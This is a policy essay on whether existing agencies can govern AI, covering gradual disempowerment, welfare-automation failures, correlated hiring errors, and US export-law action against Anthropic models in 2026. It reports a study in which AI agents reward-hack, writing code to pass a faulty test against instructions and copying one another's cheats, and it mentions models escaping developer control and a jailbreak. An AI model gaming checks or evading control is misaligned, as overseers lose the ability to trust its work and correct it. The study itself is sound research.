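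*A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2024), by the political philosopher Danielle Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, starts from what people need in a democracy. They argue that people flourish only if they can govern their own lives. This requires privacy and freedom from discrimination, which existing rules mostly aim to protect. But it also requires a share in governing the community and a place in the productive economy, which those rules largely neglect. Allen and colleagues call their position power-sharing liberalism.

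One example is software that helps judges decide whether to grant bail. A biased prediction can harm a defendant, and discrimination law may offer a remedy. But if judges gradually hand their decisions over to the software, people may stop seeing the courts as legitimate, and it is hard to name a regulator responsible for noticing that.

Allen and colleagues think existing agencies can handle near-term harms, but they want a new agency or task force to track emerging capabilities. They also want every agency to look for ways technology could serve the public, and they want large investments in public goods and democracy. This is the most ambitious form of the fifth step. Evidence about AI alone could not establish it, because someone who trusts market experiments as much as Cowen does could accept all their facts and still not want governments to steer technology this way.

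### A different worry: catastrophe from a single system

This objection differs from the fear that one superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe, though people often confuse the two. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) helps to separate them. In what she calls a decisive catastrophe, a system far more capable than people causes an abrupt disaster. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She imagines years of manipulation, surveillance and job losses, followed by a cyberattack on power grids across three continents.

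The broader-institutions objection requires neither. Biased hiring throughout an economy would be worth preventing even if civilization were never in danger.

Kasirzadeh also recommends different institutions for the two kinds of catastrophe. For a decisive catastrophe, she recommends central control of advanced AI development, similar to the international system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. For an accumulative one, she wants a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole financial system. Existing agencies could form a large part of that network.

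Kasirzadeh recommends both a body that licenses frontier developers and existing agencies such as employment regulators, because neither could do the other's work. The licensing body wouldn't notice that most employers had bought the same faulty hiring software, and an employment regulator wouldn't notice a model escaping its developer's control during a test.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary automation could cause people to lose influence permanently, even if no AI system seizes power. They reason that companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending and taxes. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. People might stay prosperous for a long time, which would hide their loss of influence.

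*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds that no single agent or event causes a gradual loss of control. Much of the prevention would therefore have to happen where society adopts AI, and would include making sure that people can still meet their basic needs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection that existing agencies are not enough doesn't depend on that assumption, because it also concerns wider use of present systems.

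### Whether a "broader vision" is too vague to act on

An official told that society needs a broader vision may reasonably ask what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. An agency also could not easily refuse to approve a product for failing to advance human flourishing, because a court might well find that decision arbitrary.

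Kasirzadeh considers the related complaint that nobody could track so many small disruptions. She replies that recognizing how they interact would let regulators design better monitoring, with early warnings when critical thresholds are near. But she doesn't say how to set those thresholds. Financial regulators can count loans and losses, but regulators watching for the erosion of public trust would first have to agree on how to measure it.

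In a paper for the Hoover Institution, the physicist Steven Koonin objects to treating AI regulation as one project. A country can regulate how people use AI within its borders, but developers work in dozens of countries, and no single government can limit what they build. Proposals that don't distinguish use from development can make development seem easier to control than it is.

Vagueness is a serious problem for the widest versions of the objection but less so for the narrower ones. Under Korinek's test, an official can describe a harm, see which agencies' powers cover it, and find out whether any of them must act. If none must, someone needs to be given the responsibility, whether or not people agree on a vision of the future.

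### Whether planning ahead would entrench mistakes

Planning for an imagined future could leave society with rules for problems that never appear. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* calls this "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rule-making, a phrase it borrows from William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency. A new agency might be no quicker to correct such a rule than NHTSA was with its throttle standard.

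Well-meant rules can also do harm from the start. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, examines proposals to make developers disclose information, register, obtain licences or undergo audits. It concludes that each could fail to achieve its aim, and that some could worsen the problem or create new ones. Licensing, for instance, might impede useful safety research and favour large companies. But an existing agency with new licensing powers would face the same difficulties, so the brief is a stronger argument against particular tools than against new institutions.

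Lazar has the most careful answer to the charge of speculation. He admits that people are bad at predicting the social effects of technology, so he says they should ask which hazards and opportunities would arise if current AI gained some plausible new ability and entered a society much like today's, rather than forecast how everything will turn out. He calls the range of futures that people can understand this way the "technological horizon".

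Lazar's main example is AI agents. They might remain unreliable for years, match a competent computer user, or surpass people at everything, and researchers can study the consequences of each without knowing which will happen. Since large platform companies already have considerable power over their users, he expects agents to push towards further concentration of power. He presents this as one hazard to reduce, and other forces may outweigh it.

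Lazar thinks looking ahead is most useful when technology is advancing rapidly, discoveries could reach the public quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people can influence them beforehand. He acknowledges that how quickly AI will spread is contentious. As an example of success, he cites researchers' early warnings that machine learning could discriminate against minorities. The harm has so far been smaller than their work might have led people to fear. Lazar credits the warnings, but the harm would also have been smaller than feared if the warnings had been exaggerated. In any case, the researchers did not need a new agency to issue them.

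Lazar's method supports planning for AI agents in the present labour market better than it supports designing institutions for an economy that agents mostly run. It keeps today's institutions roughly fixed, while the objection is partly about how automation would change them. Lazar recognizes this difficulty for AI that transforms nearly every part of society, but he still suspects that such AI is within the horizon, because existing companies would probably build it from systems similar to today's.

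Kolt would use several unrelated kinds of regulation and continually test new ones, to limit the damage if any one of them is based on a wrong guess. But companies would have to comply with more rules in the meantime.

### Whether concern about the future neglects the present

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (September 2025) say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that investigates automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but rejects superintelligence as the sole focus. They think many people who discuss superintelligence treat its arrival as inevitable, when society could still decide what kinds of AI it wants.

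They also object to a calculation common in longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. A 1% chance of preventing a trillion future people from existing would count as a loss of ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. Almost any present injustice looks small by comparison. But the 1% is someone's opinion, not an observed frequency, and the multiplication makes it look more certain than it is. They think this reasoning also influences funding, and note that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

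Arbel and colleagues think the choice between present and future harms is a false one, because rules against present harms can provide a basis for later rules and the two concerns together can attract a larger coalition. Allen and colleagues see the choice as an organizational problem that governments can solve by giving the tasks to different agencies. Loi and colleagues accept that the two kinds of work could in theory help each other, but think they can't while one side's method always gives its own concerns overwhelming weight.

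In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect people's concerns. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), people who encountered the narratives became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. Hoes put the conclusion cautiously in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

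The experiment concerned individuals, and the 2026 review notes that it doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Although people can worry about two things at once, an inspector who spends a week on one case has less time for others. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of existential risk causes the hype and corporate influence that critics blame on it. But it accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from current harms.

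The complaint is weakest against institutions that would track present harms as they grow. To find out whether most employers' hiring software made the same mistakes, officials would have to start with the software employers use today. Loi and colleagues themselves want today's decisions to leave behind "institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives".

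## How automation could enlarge present harms

Automation could make present harms worse in at least five ways. Organisations could make more wrong decisions than anyone can review, many organisations could make the same mistake about the same people, and fewer officials might be able to make exceptions. Automated systems could also affect one another in ways that none of their owners intended. Income and bargaining power could move from workers to company owners.

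Some of the best evidence comes from Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, where governments automated parts of their welfare systems and wrongly accused many people of owing money or committing fraud. None of these systems used anything like a frontier model, so the cases are better evidence about automation than about advanced AI.

### More decisions than anyone can review

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraudulent claims. The system referred some cases to an investigator and decided the rest automatically. Appeals settled only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total.

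Michigan's Talent Investment Agency, the unemployment agency's parent body, later reviewed the 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. It reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that it had reversed 85% of the fraud findings the computer had made alone and 44% of those an investigator had also handled. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70% of the cases it reviewed. Most of these people had received too much money, but by mistake rather than fraud.

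An agency that relied on complaints would have missed all of these errors. This fits Smuha's point that people often don't know they have grounds to challenge a decision, or can't prove it.

More automation would add to the problem, because software makes decisions so cheaply that an organisation may make many more of them. Suppose that decisions grow tenfold while the error rate halves, and that everyone who suffers an error complains:

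| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions, and so complaints | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Complaints the agency can review | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of complaints reviewed | 10% | 2% |

Errors grow fivefold even though the software is twice as accurate. If the same share of victims complain, complaints also grow fivefold, and the agency would need five times as many reviewers to keep checking 10% of them. But if automation makes errors harder to notice, a smaller share will complain, and the agency will appear to be coping better than it is.

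Defenders of automation can reply that computers leave records, so an auditor can check a random sample of decisions instead of waiting for complaints. A sample of 1,000 decisions gives the error rate to within about three percentage points, whether the total is one million or ten million. If many errors have the same cause, the agency can correct them together, much as Michigan did when it reviewed its old cases.

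Checking a sample of decisions catches common errors but usually misses rare ones. An error that affects one decision in 100,000 would occur about 100 times in ten million decisions, but a sample of 1,000 would have only a 1% chance of including it. Someone also has to work out the right answer in each sampled case. For a fraud finding, this requires determining what the person knew and intended, which the computer's records may not show.

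Compensation was also slow for some victims after the errors were found. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people, and notes that victims waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that only about 3,200 people had joined the lawsuit. The state's own review reached far more people and led to refunds of over $20.8 million without anyone having to sue.

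### The same mistake in many places

Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated the same mistake for hundreds of thousands of people. It looked for overpaid benefits by income averaging, which takes a person's annual income from tax records and assumes they earned it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging assigns them A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing, so an honest claimant appears to have hidden income. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. MiDAS had a similar fault in some cases, because it used quarterly wages that people had not earned in the weeks for which they claimed benefits.

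A welfare claimant has only one government to apply to, but a jobseeker wrongly rejected by one employer can usually try another. That protection weakens if the employers all use the same software.

Suppose ten employers each reject half of all qualified applicants. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. If all ten use one model in the same way, the chance is 50%. Out of 10,000 qualified applicants, all ten employers would reject about 10 in the first case and 5,000 in the second. Each employer rejects half of them in both cases, so an inspector who examined the employers one at a time would see no change.

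Even a little variety greatly reduces the share of applicants rejected everywhere. If nine employers use the same model and the tenth judges independently, that share falls from 50% to 25%. If five use the same model and five judge independently, it falls to about 1.6%.

Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes. Their decisions were never fully independent, because they read the same CVs and often have the same prejudices. They also won't all use a shared model the same way, since one may interview the top 50 applicants and another the top 500.

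In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed a mathematical model of two firms hiring from the same pool. Each firm could use a common algorithm or its own, less accurate evaluator. They proved that both firms may sensibly choose the algorithm and yet make worse hires overall than if neither had. When both use the same ranking, the second firm to choose can't correct the ranking's mistakes.

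In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues used standard fairness datasets to measure how often separate systems failed the same individual, compared with what chance would produce. Systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for systems built on a shared general-purpose model, and depended on how developers had adapted it. Two hiring products built on the same model may therefore still make different mistakes. The study did not observe real employers.

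A shared model may also be less biased than the managers it replaces, and correcting it once could help applicants to all ten employers. But better accuracy doesn't remove correlated error, the same mistake made in many places because systems share a model, data or design. If the shared model rejected only 30% of qualified applicants, every employer would make better decisions than before, but all ten would reject the same 30%.

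### Nobody left to make an exception

An official who handles a case can notice when the rules have produced an absurd result and act on it. Automation can remove this safeguard, but so can legislation, and the law caused much of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits affair.

In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, recommended a hardship clause that would let the tax service depart from the rules in extreme cases. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the cabinet refused, in effect because the service handled so many payments that it should "operate like a machine". Parliament passed the law without a general hardship clause. Officials later held that a parent who made a small error, such as failing to pay the full personal contribution, had to repay the whole allowance.

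In 2013, the Dutch tax service adopted a risk model trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that staff checked the applications the model selected by hand, but could not see why it had given someone a high score. The tax service also had a financial reason to find fault, because it had received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by reducing incorrect payments. It falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud.

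*Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (NL Times, 2023) quotes testimony about the decisions in the scandal: "They were not automated decisions." A second parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), blamed the cabinet, parliament, the administration and the courts. People took part in the decisions throughout, but this did little good because the law gave them so little discretion and the model's output came without reasons.

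Robodebt is a clearer case of automation removing people. The royal commission that investigated the scheme found that its first online phase had "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes this finding and contrasts the system with a compliance officer, who would investigate a case, check for discrepancies and contact the people involved. An officer might have asked the claimant in the earlier example when they lost their job.

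But ministers and senior officials could still have stopped the scheme. The royal commission concluded that it was apparent by the beginning of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. Figures in the Australian Government's *Government Response* (2023) imply that about 930,000 of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews came after that. The scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court had found it unlawful. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts its total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

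In Michigan, cases that an investigator had handled contained fewer errors than cases the computer had decided alone, though the two groups may have included different kinds of cases. Investigators still got 44% of their unappealed cases wrong. If a law requires a human to review each decision, an organisation could satisfy it by employing someone to approve whatever the computer recommends. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* predicts that organisations will respond to AI rules in general this way, complying on paper while the harm continues elsewhere, but it offers no data.

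The best argument for automation here is that human discretion can also be unfair. An official may make exceptions for people who are articulate, or who resemble the official, and leave no record of why. An investigator could at least find that the Dutch model used citizenship, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority established that this use was discriminatory.

Amnesty International (2026) argues that nobody can design a neutral system for predicting fraud, because data about people reflects past injustice. That may well be true, but officials choosing whom to investigate also rely on experience. For a government deciding whether to automate, it matters more whether the software would be less biased than those officials. The software could be less biased and still be unable to help someone whose circumstances its designers had not foreseen.

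### Systems that affect one another

Automated systems can cause harm together even if each works as its owner intended. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses the crash as an example of harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. People intervened and reversed the damage, and the following month the SEC approved new rules to pause trading in a share after a sudden large movement. So an existing agency can deal with such interactions when they happen inside the market it oversees.

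Critch and Russell also imagine a feedback loop between hiring and policing. Employers use a public algorithm to screen out applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm, which treats unemployment as a warning sign, so they arrest more unemployed people. News of the arrests becomes new data that appears to confirm the algorithm's predictions. An employment regulator would see only the hiring, and a police watchdog would see only the arrests. Each step in this fictional loop resembles something employers or police could do with present technology.

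There is more evidence on prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated markets in which simple learning programs set prices each round and adjusted them based on the resulting profits. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate. In markets with two sellers, they typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. A cartel is held together by the threat that if one member cuts its price, the others will respond by cutting theirs. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded in this way, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

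The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which raises doubts about whether it could happen in a real market. A study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, suggests that it can. They inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in their pricing. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. The researchers couldn't observe the software directly, so the study doesn't prove that the programs had learned to collude.

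AI agents could interact in many more ways than programs that only set prices. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield warned Canadian legislators about agents that buy, sell, create products and run websites. She argued that Canada's proposed AI law and the EU's approach focused on whether a product harms individuals and neglected the effects on whole markets and institutions when huge numbers of agents act in them. She wanted every regulator to study how such systems would affect its own field. This work would fall to existing agencies, but studying each field separately could miss a loop that runs through several of them.

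*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) tested how reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded instead of doing the work properly, spreads among agents. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests used to check their code was faulty. They could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

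When agents running one of the models worked alone, only 7% cheated. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also planted a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

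Other results were more encouraging:

- Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, never cheated. In all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.
- In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. This fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two.
- Cheating in the large networks did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

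All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the experiments don't establish that agents would copy fraud or price-fixing. But they weaken the case for judging a model only by how it behaves alone, which is how a regulator approving one product at a time would normally test it.

Some hope that automated regulators could police automated companies. An AI inspector could check every transaction, faster than any human inspector. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated, although the reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats they saw. Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from learning the method. However, a rejection was only a label in a shared file. A fine or the loss of a licence might deter a company from using agents that cheat.

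The welfare cases are another reason for caution, because MiDAS and Robodebt were themselves automated enforcement systems. They checked far more cases than people could have. They were also wrong so often that governments had to reverse tens of thousands of decisions in Michigan and repay hundreds of thousands of people in Australia. An automated regulator would therefore need someone else to audit its decisions.

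### Income and bargaining power

Workers can bargain because employers need them. If software can do a job almost as well, an employer has less to fear from a strike or a resignation, and may offer smaller pay rises even if it dismisses no one. More of the firm's income then goes to its owners.

The change may also be hard to see at first. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over moving goods while people continue to pick and pack them. The workers keep their jobs, so employment statistics barely change, but the workers' hours, pace and pay might. Liu adds that labour agencies mostly deal with jobs and firms, while competition agencies look for power in particular markets. A company that supplies the model behind many robots could gain power over employers in several industries at once. Liu acknowledges that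 most of the large-scale evidence so far concerns conventional factory robots.

US figures are consistent with income shifting away from workers. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income (the total income earned from production in the country), International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026). That put 2026 on track to be the first year with a share below half since 1929, the earliest year on record.

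The figure measures how income was divided, but it is weak evidence of how much of the change AI caused. Employees' share had been falling gradually, with interruptions, since about 1970. Their pay can rise while their share falls if other incomes rise faster. Gross domestic income also includes an allowance for equipment wearing out, which grows when companies buy short-lived computer chips.

AI could also have reduced the share without replacing any workers, because companies that sell chips and computing power have made large profits from the AI boom. To find out whether AI was weakening workers' position, researchers would have to compare pay and hours in similar jobs, firms or industries that had adopted it to different degrees. The employment research described earlier has produced mixed results.

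Kulveit and colleagues expect a much larger change. Their argument for gradual disempowerment is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Businesses, for instance, have a reason to produce what people want because workers spend their wages. Kulveit and colleagues give labour's share of US output as around 60% for more than a century. (That can't be compared directly with the 49.6%, because it is a different measure.)

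If AI did most of the work, fewer people would have wages to spend or be able to strike. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to faster, cheaper competitors. Young people would have less reason to train for jobs that software might soon do, and employers less reason to train them, so the change would be harder to reverse. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the governments that might otherwise restrain them. People who lost influence in one area of life would therefore find it harder to keep it in others.

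Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy, perhaps because the government gives everyone an income, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because automated businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Critch and Russell describe a similar outcome, in which fully automated companies trade mainly with one another and eventually no longer need human customers.

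The argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people across nearly all work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it could do the new tasks too. If people keep an advantage in a lot of valuable work, they will keep much of their bargaining power.

It is also uncertain how much political influence depends on work. Pensioners earn little from employment, but politicians listen to them because they vote. Norway has remained democratic even though its government receives large oil revenues. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in societies that still depend on workers, and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil. Both examples nevertheless suggest that political rights can protect people who have little economic leverage, at least if those rights are well established.

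Audits and automated inspectors offer little help here, because employers may not be breaking any law. However, automation may make goods cheaper, and legislatures can tax the gains and distribute them. This could prevent poverty, but it would not by itself restore people's bargaining power, because they would depend on the government for income they used to earn.

### What more resources would fix

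An existing agency with enough staff, data and computing power could do a lot to address some of these mechanisms. For others, it would also need a new law, or a legislature would have to make the decision.

| Mechanism | What more resources could achieve | What an agency might still lack |
|---|---|---|
| More decisions than anyone can review | Random audits, and correction of similar errors together | A reliable way to find rare errors |
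| The same mistake in many places | Tests of widely used models | A legal ground to act if no protected group suffers more than others |
| Nobody left to make an exception | More people to hear appeals | Discretion, if the law allows none |
| Systems that affect one another | Monitoring and emergency pauses within one market | Responsibility for effects that cross fields |
| Income and bargaining power | Better statistics on tasks, hours and pay | Authority to decide how society divides income |

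The volume of decisions is the easiest problem to deal with, because Michigan showed that an agency can re-examine tens of thousands of cases without waiting for appeals. But an agency cannot be relied on to audit itself. Australia's Robodebt royal commission recommended a body to monitor government agencies' automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

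Shared models raise a legal difficulty that more money would not solve. Suppose the 5,000 people whom all ten employers rejected were a fair cross-section of the applicants by race, sex and age. They would have suffered a serious harm, but the EEOC would have no obvious reason to intervene under American discrimination law, because it could test the model and find no bias against any protected group.

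Pricing software raises a similar difficulty. Competition law generally prohibits agreements to fix prices, but if two programs learn to keep prices high without communicating, that may not count as an agreement. The FTC could try to use its wider power over unfair methods of competition, but a court would have to agree that the power covers such cases.

Agencies can manage some harms that are invisible in any single case. Critch and Russell point out that a small amount of lead in one meal has no noticeable effect, but years of such meals can damage mental health. The US Food and Drug Administration can limit the total because it is legally responsible for food safety and because laboratories can measure lead. An agency could do the same for some effects of automation if a legislature gave it the responsibility and it had something equally definite to measure.

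Regulatory agencies have limited power over how much of the economy's income goes to workers. Better statistics could reveal a shift from workers to owners sooner, and labour and competition agencies could stop employers from using unlawful means to hold down pay. But if lawful automation causes the shift, any response would have to come through taxes, benefits, ownership or labour law, which elected legislatures control.

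## Whether existing law reaches general-purpose models

An agency that notices a harm still needs a statute that allows it to act. American regulatory statutes usually cover a product, a type of firm or a kind of conduct. The FAA has authority over aircraft, NHTSA over road vehicles and the EEOC over employers. A general-purpose model is none of these. One company may use it to rank job applicants while another uses it to look for flaws in banking software, and the developer may not know about either use.

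Defenders of existing agencies reply that each use of a model has a regulator, even if the model itself doesn't. If a bank uses a model to refuse loans, the bank's regulator can hold it responsible. This works if the bank can prevent the harm, but less well if only the developer can correct the fault. It doesn't work at all while the model is still inside the company that built it, even though someone could already steal the model or it could act outside its developer's control.

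Officials who want to control the model itself must either wait for Congress or find an existing statute they can read as covering it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried the second approach with export law, in what is the best test so far of how well existing law works against a frontier risk.

### How far an agency can stretch an old statute

The Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, particularly if the agency has held it consistently for a long time, but an agency claiming a new power under an old law can't point to such a history. Congress can also explicitly give an agency discretion, and judges then check only that the agency has stayed within it.

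West Virginia v. EPA (2022) restricts agencies from claiming very large powers under vague laws. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency set limits that assumed power companies would shift from coal towards gas, wind and solar. The Court held that Congress would not have handed over so large a decision in so vague a phrase. Under this major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the law. Judges are more suspicious if the agency found the power in a little-used provision, or if Congress has repeatedly declined to grant it.

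Two Supreme Court decisions from January 2022 suggest how far an agency's authority reaches. The Court blocked a workplace safety agency's rule requiring large employers to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. The majority reasoned that COVID-19 was a danger of daily life in general. On the same day, the Court let the health department require vaccination for staff at hospitals that take Medicare and Medicaid money, because Congress had told the department to protect patients in those programs. By analogy, a rule about one AI harm in one setting has a fair chance of surviving, while a rule about a model that does some harm in every setting looks more like the rule the Court blocked.

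Old statutes can still cover new things if Congress wrote them broadly enough. In 2007 the Court held that greenhouse gases were "air pollutants" under a definition Congress had written decades earlier. The reach of the major questions doctrine is also less settled in national security and foreign trade, and the justices have disagreed about it. This matters here because the Commerce Department based its action in June on national security.

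### The order against Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. After the White House spent weeks deciding how to respond, President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told the National Security Agency to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. Developers who joined would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the government would help choose.

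Trump's order also said that nothing in this part authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The concession was smaller than it looked because, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* explains, the president cited no particular statute, and without one the courts would have quickly blocked a mandatory scheme.

Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned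 of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about the danger, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Sacks considered the result comparable to a working cyber weapon. On his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when it refused. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had shown "recklessness".

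Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. The company added that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Lutnick's letter did not describe the danger in detail, so outsiders had little basis for assessing it.

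On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked which laws he was relying on, whether less restricted models had the same capability, what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and who would decide.

The department began to relent on June 26, when it let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners. OpenAI said it was limiting the release at the government's request and didn't think such a process "should become the long-term default". The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on July 8, as the Center for American Progress recounts.

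The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and the company said Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what the company had changed to satisfy the department. Four weeks after the president ruled out a licensing requirement, Lutnick announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

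### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Export law restricts what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Most controls come from a published list of items, but BIS can also send an individual company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

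The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict all foreigners. The members of Congress understood the section on emerging technologies to require consultation between agencies and public notice, and asked whether Commerce had skipped both.

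The letter covered foreigners inside the United States through a rule on "deemed exports". If an American company shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule applies only if the company "releases" technology or source code to the foreign person.

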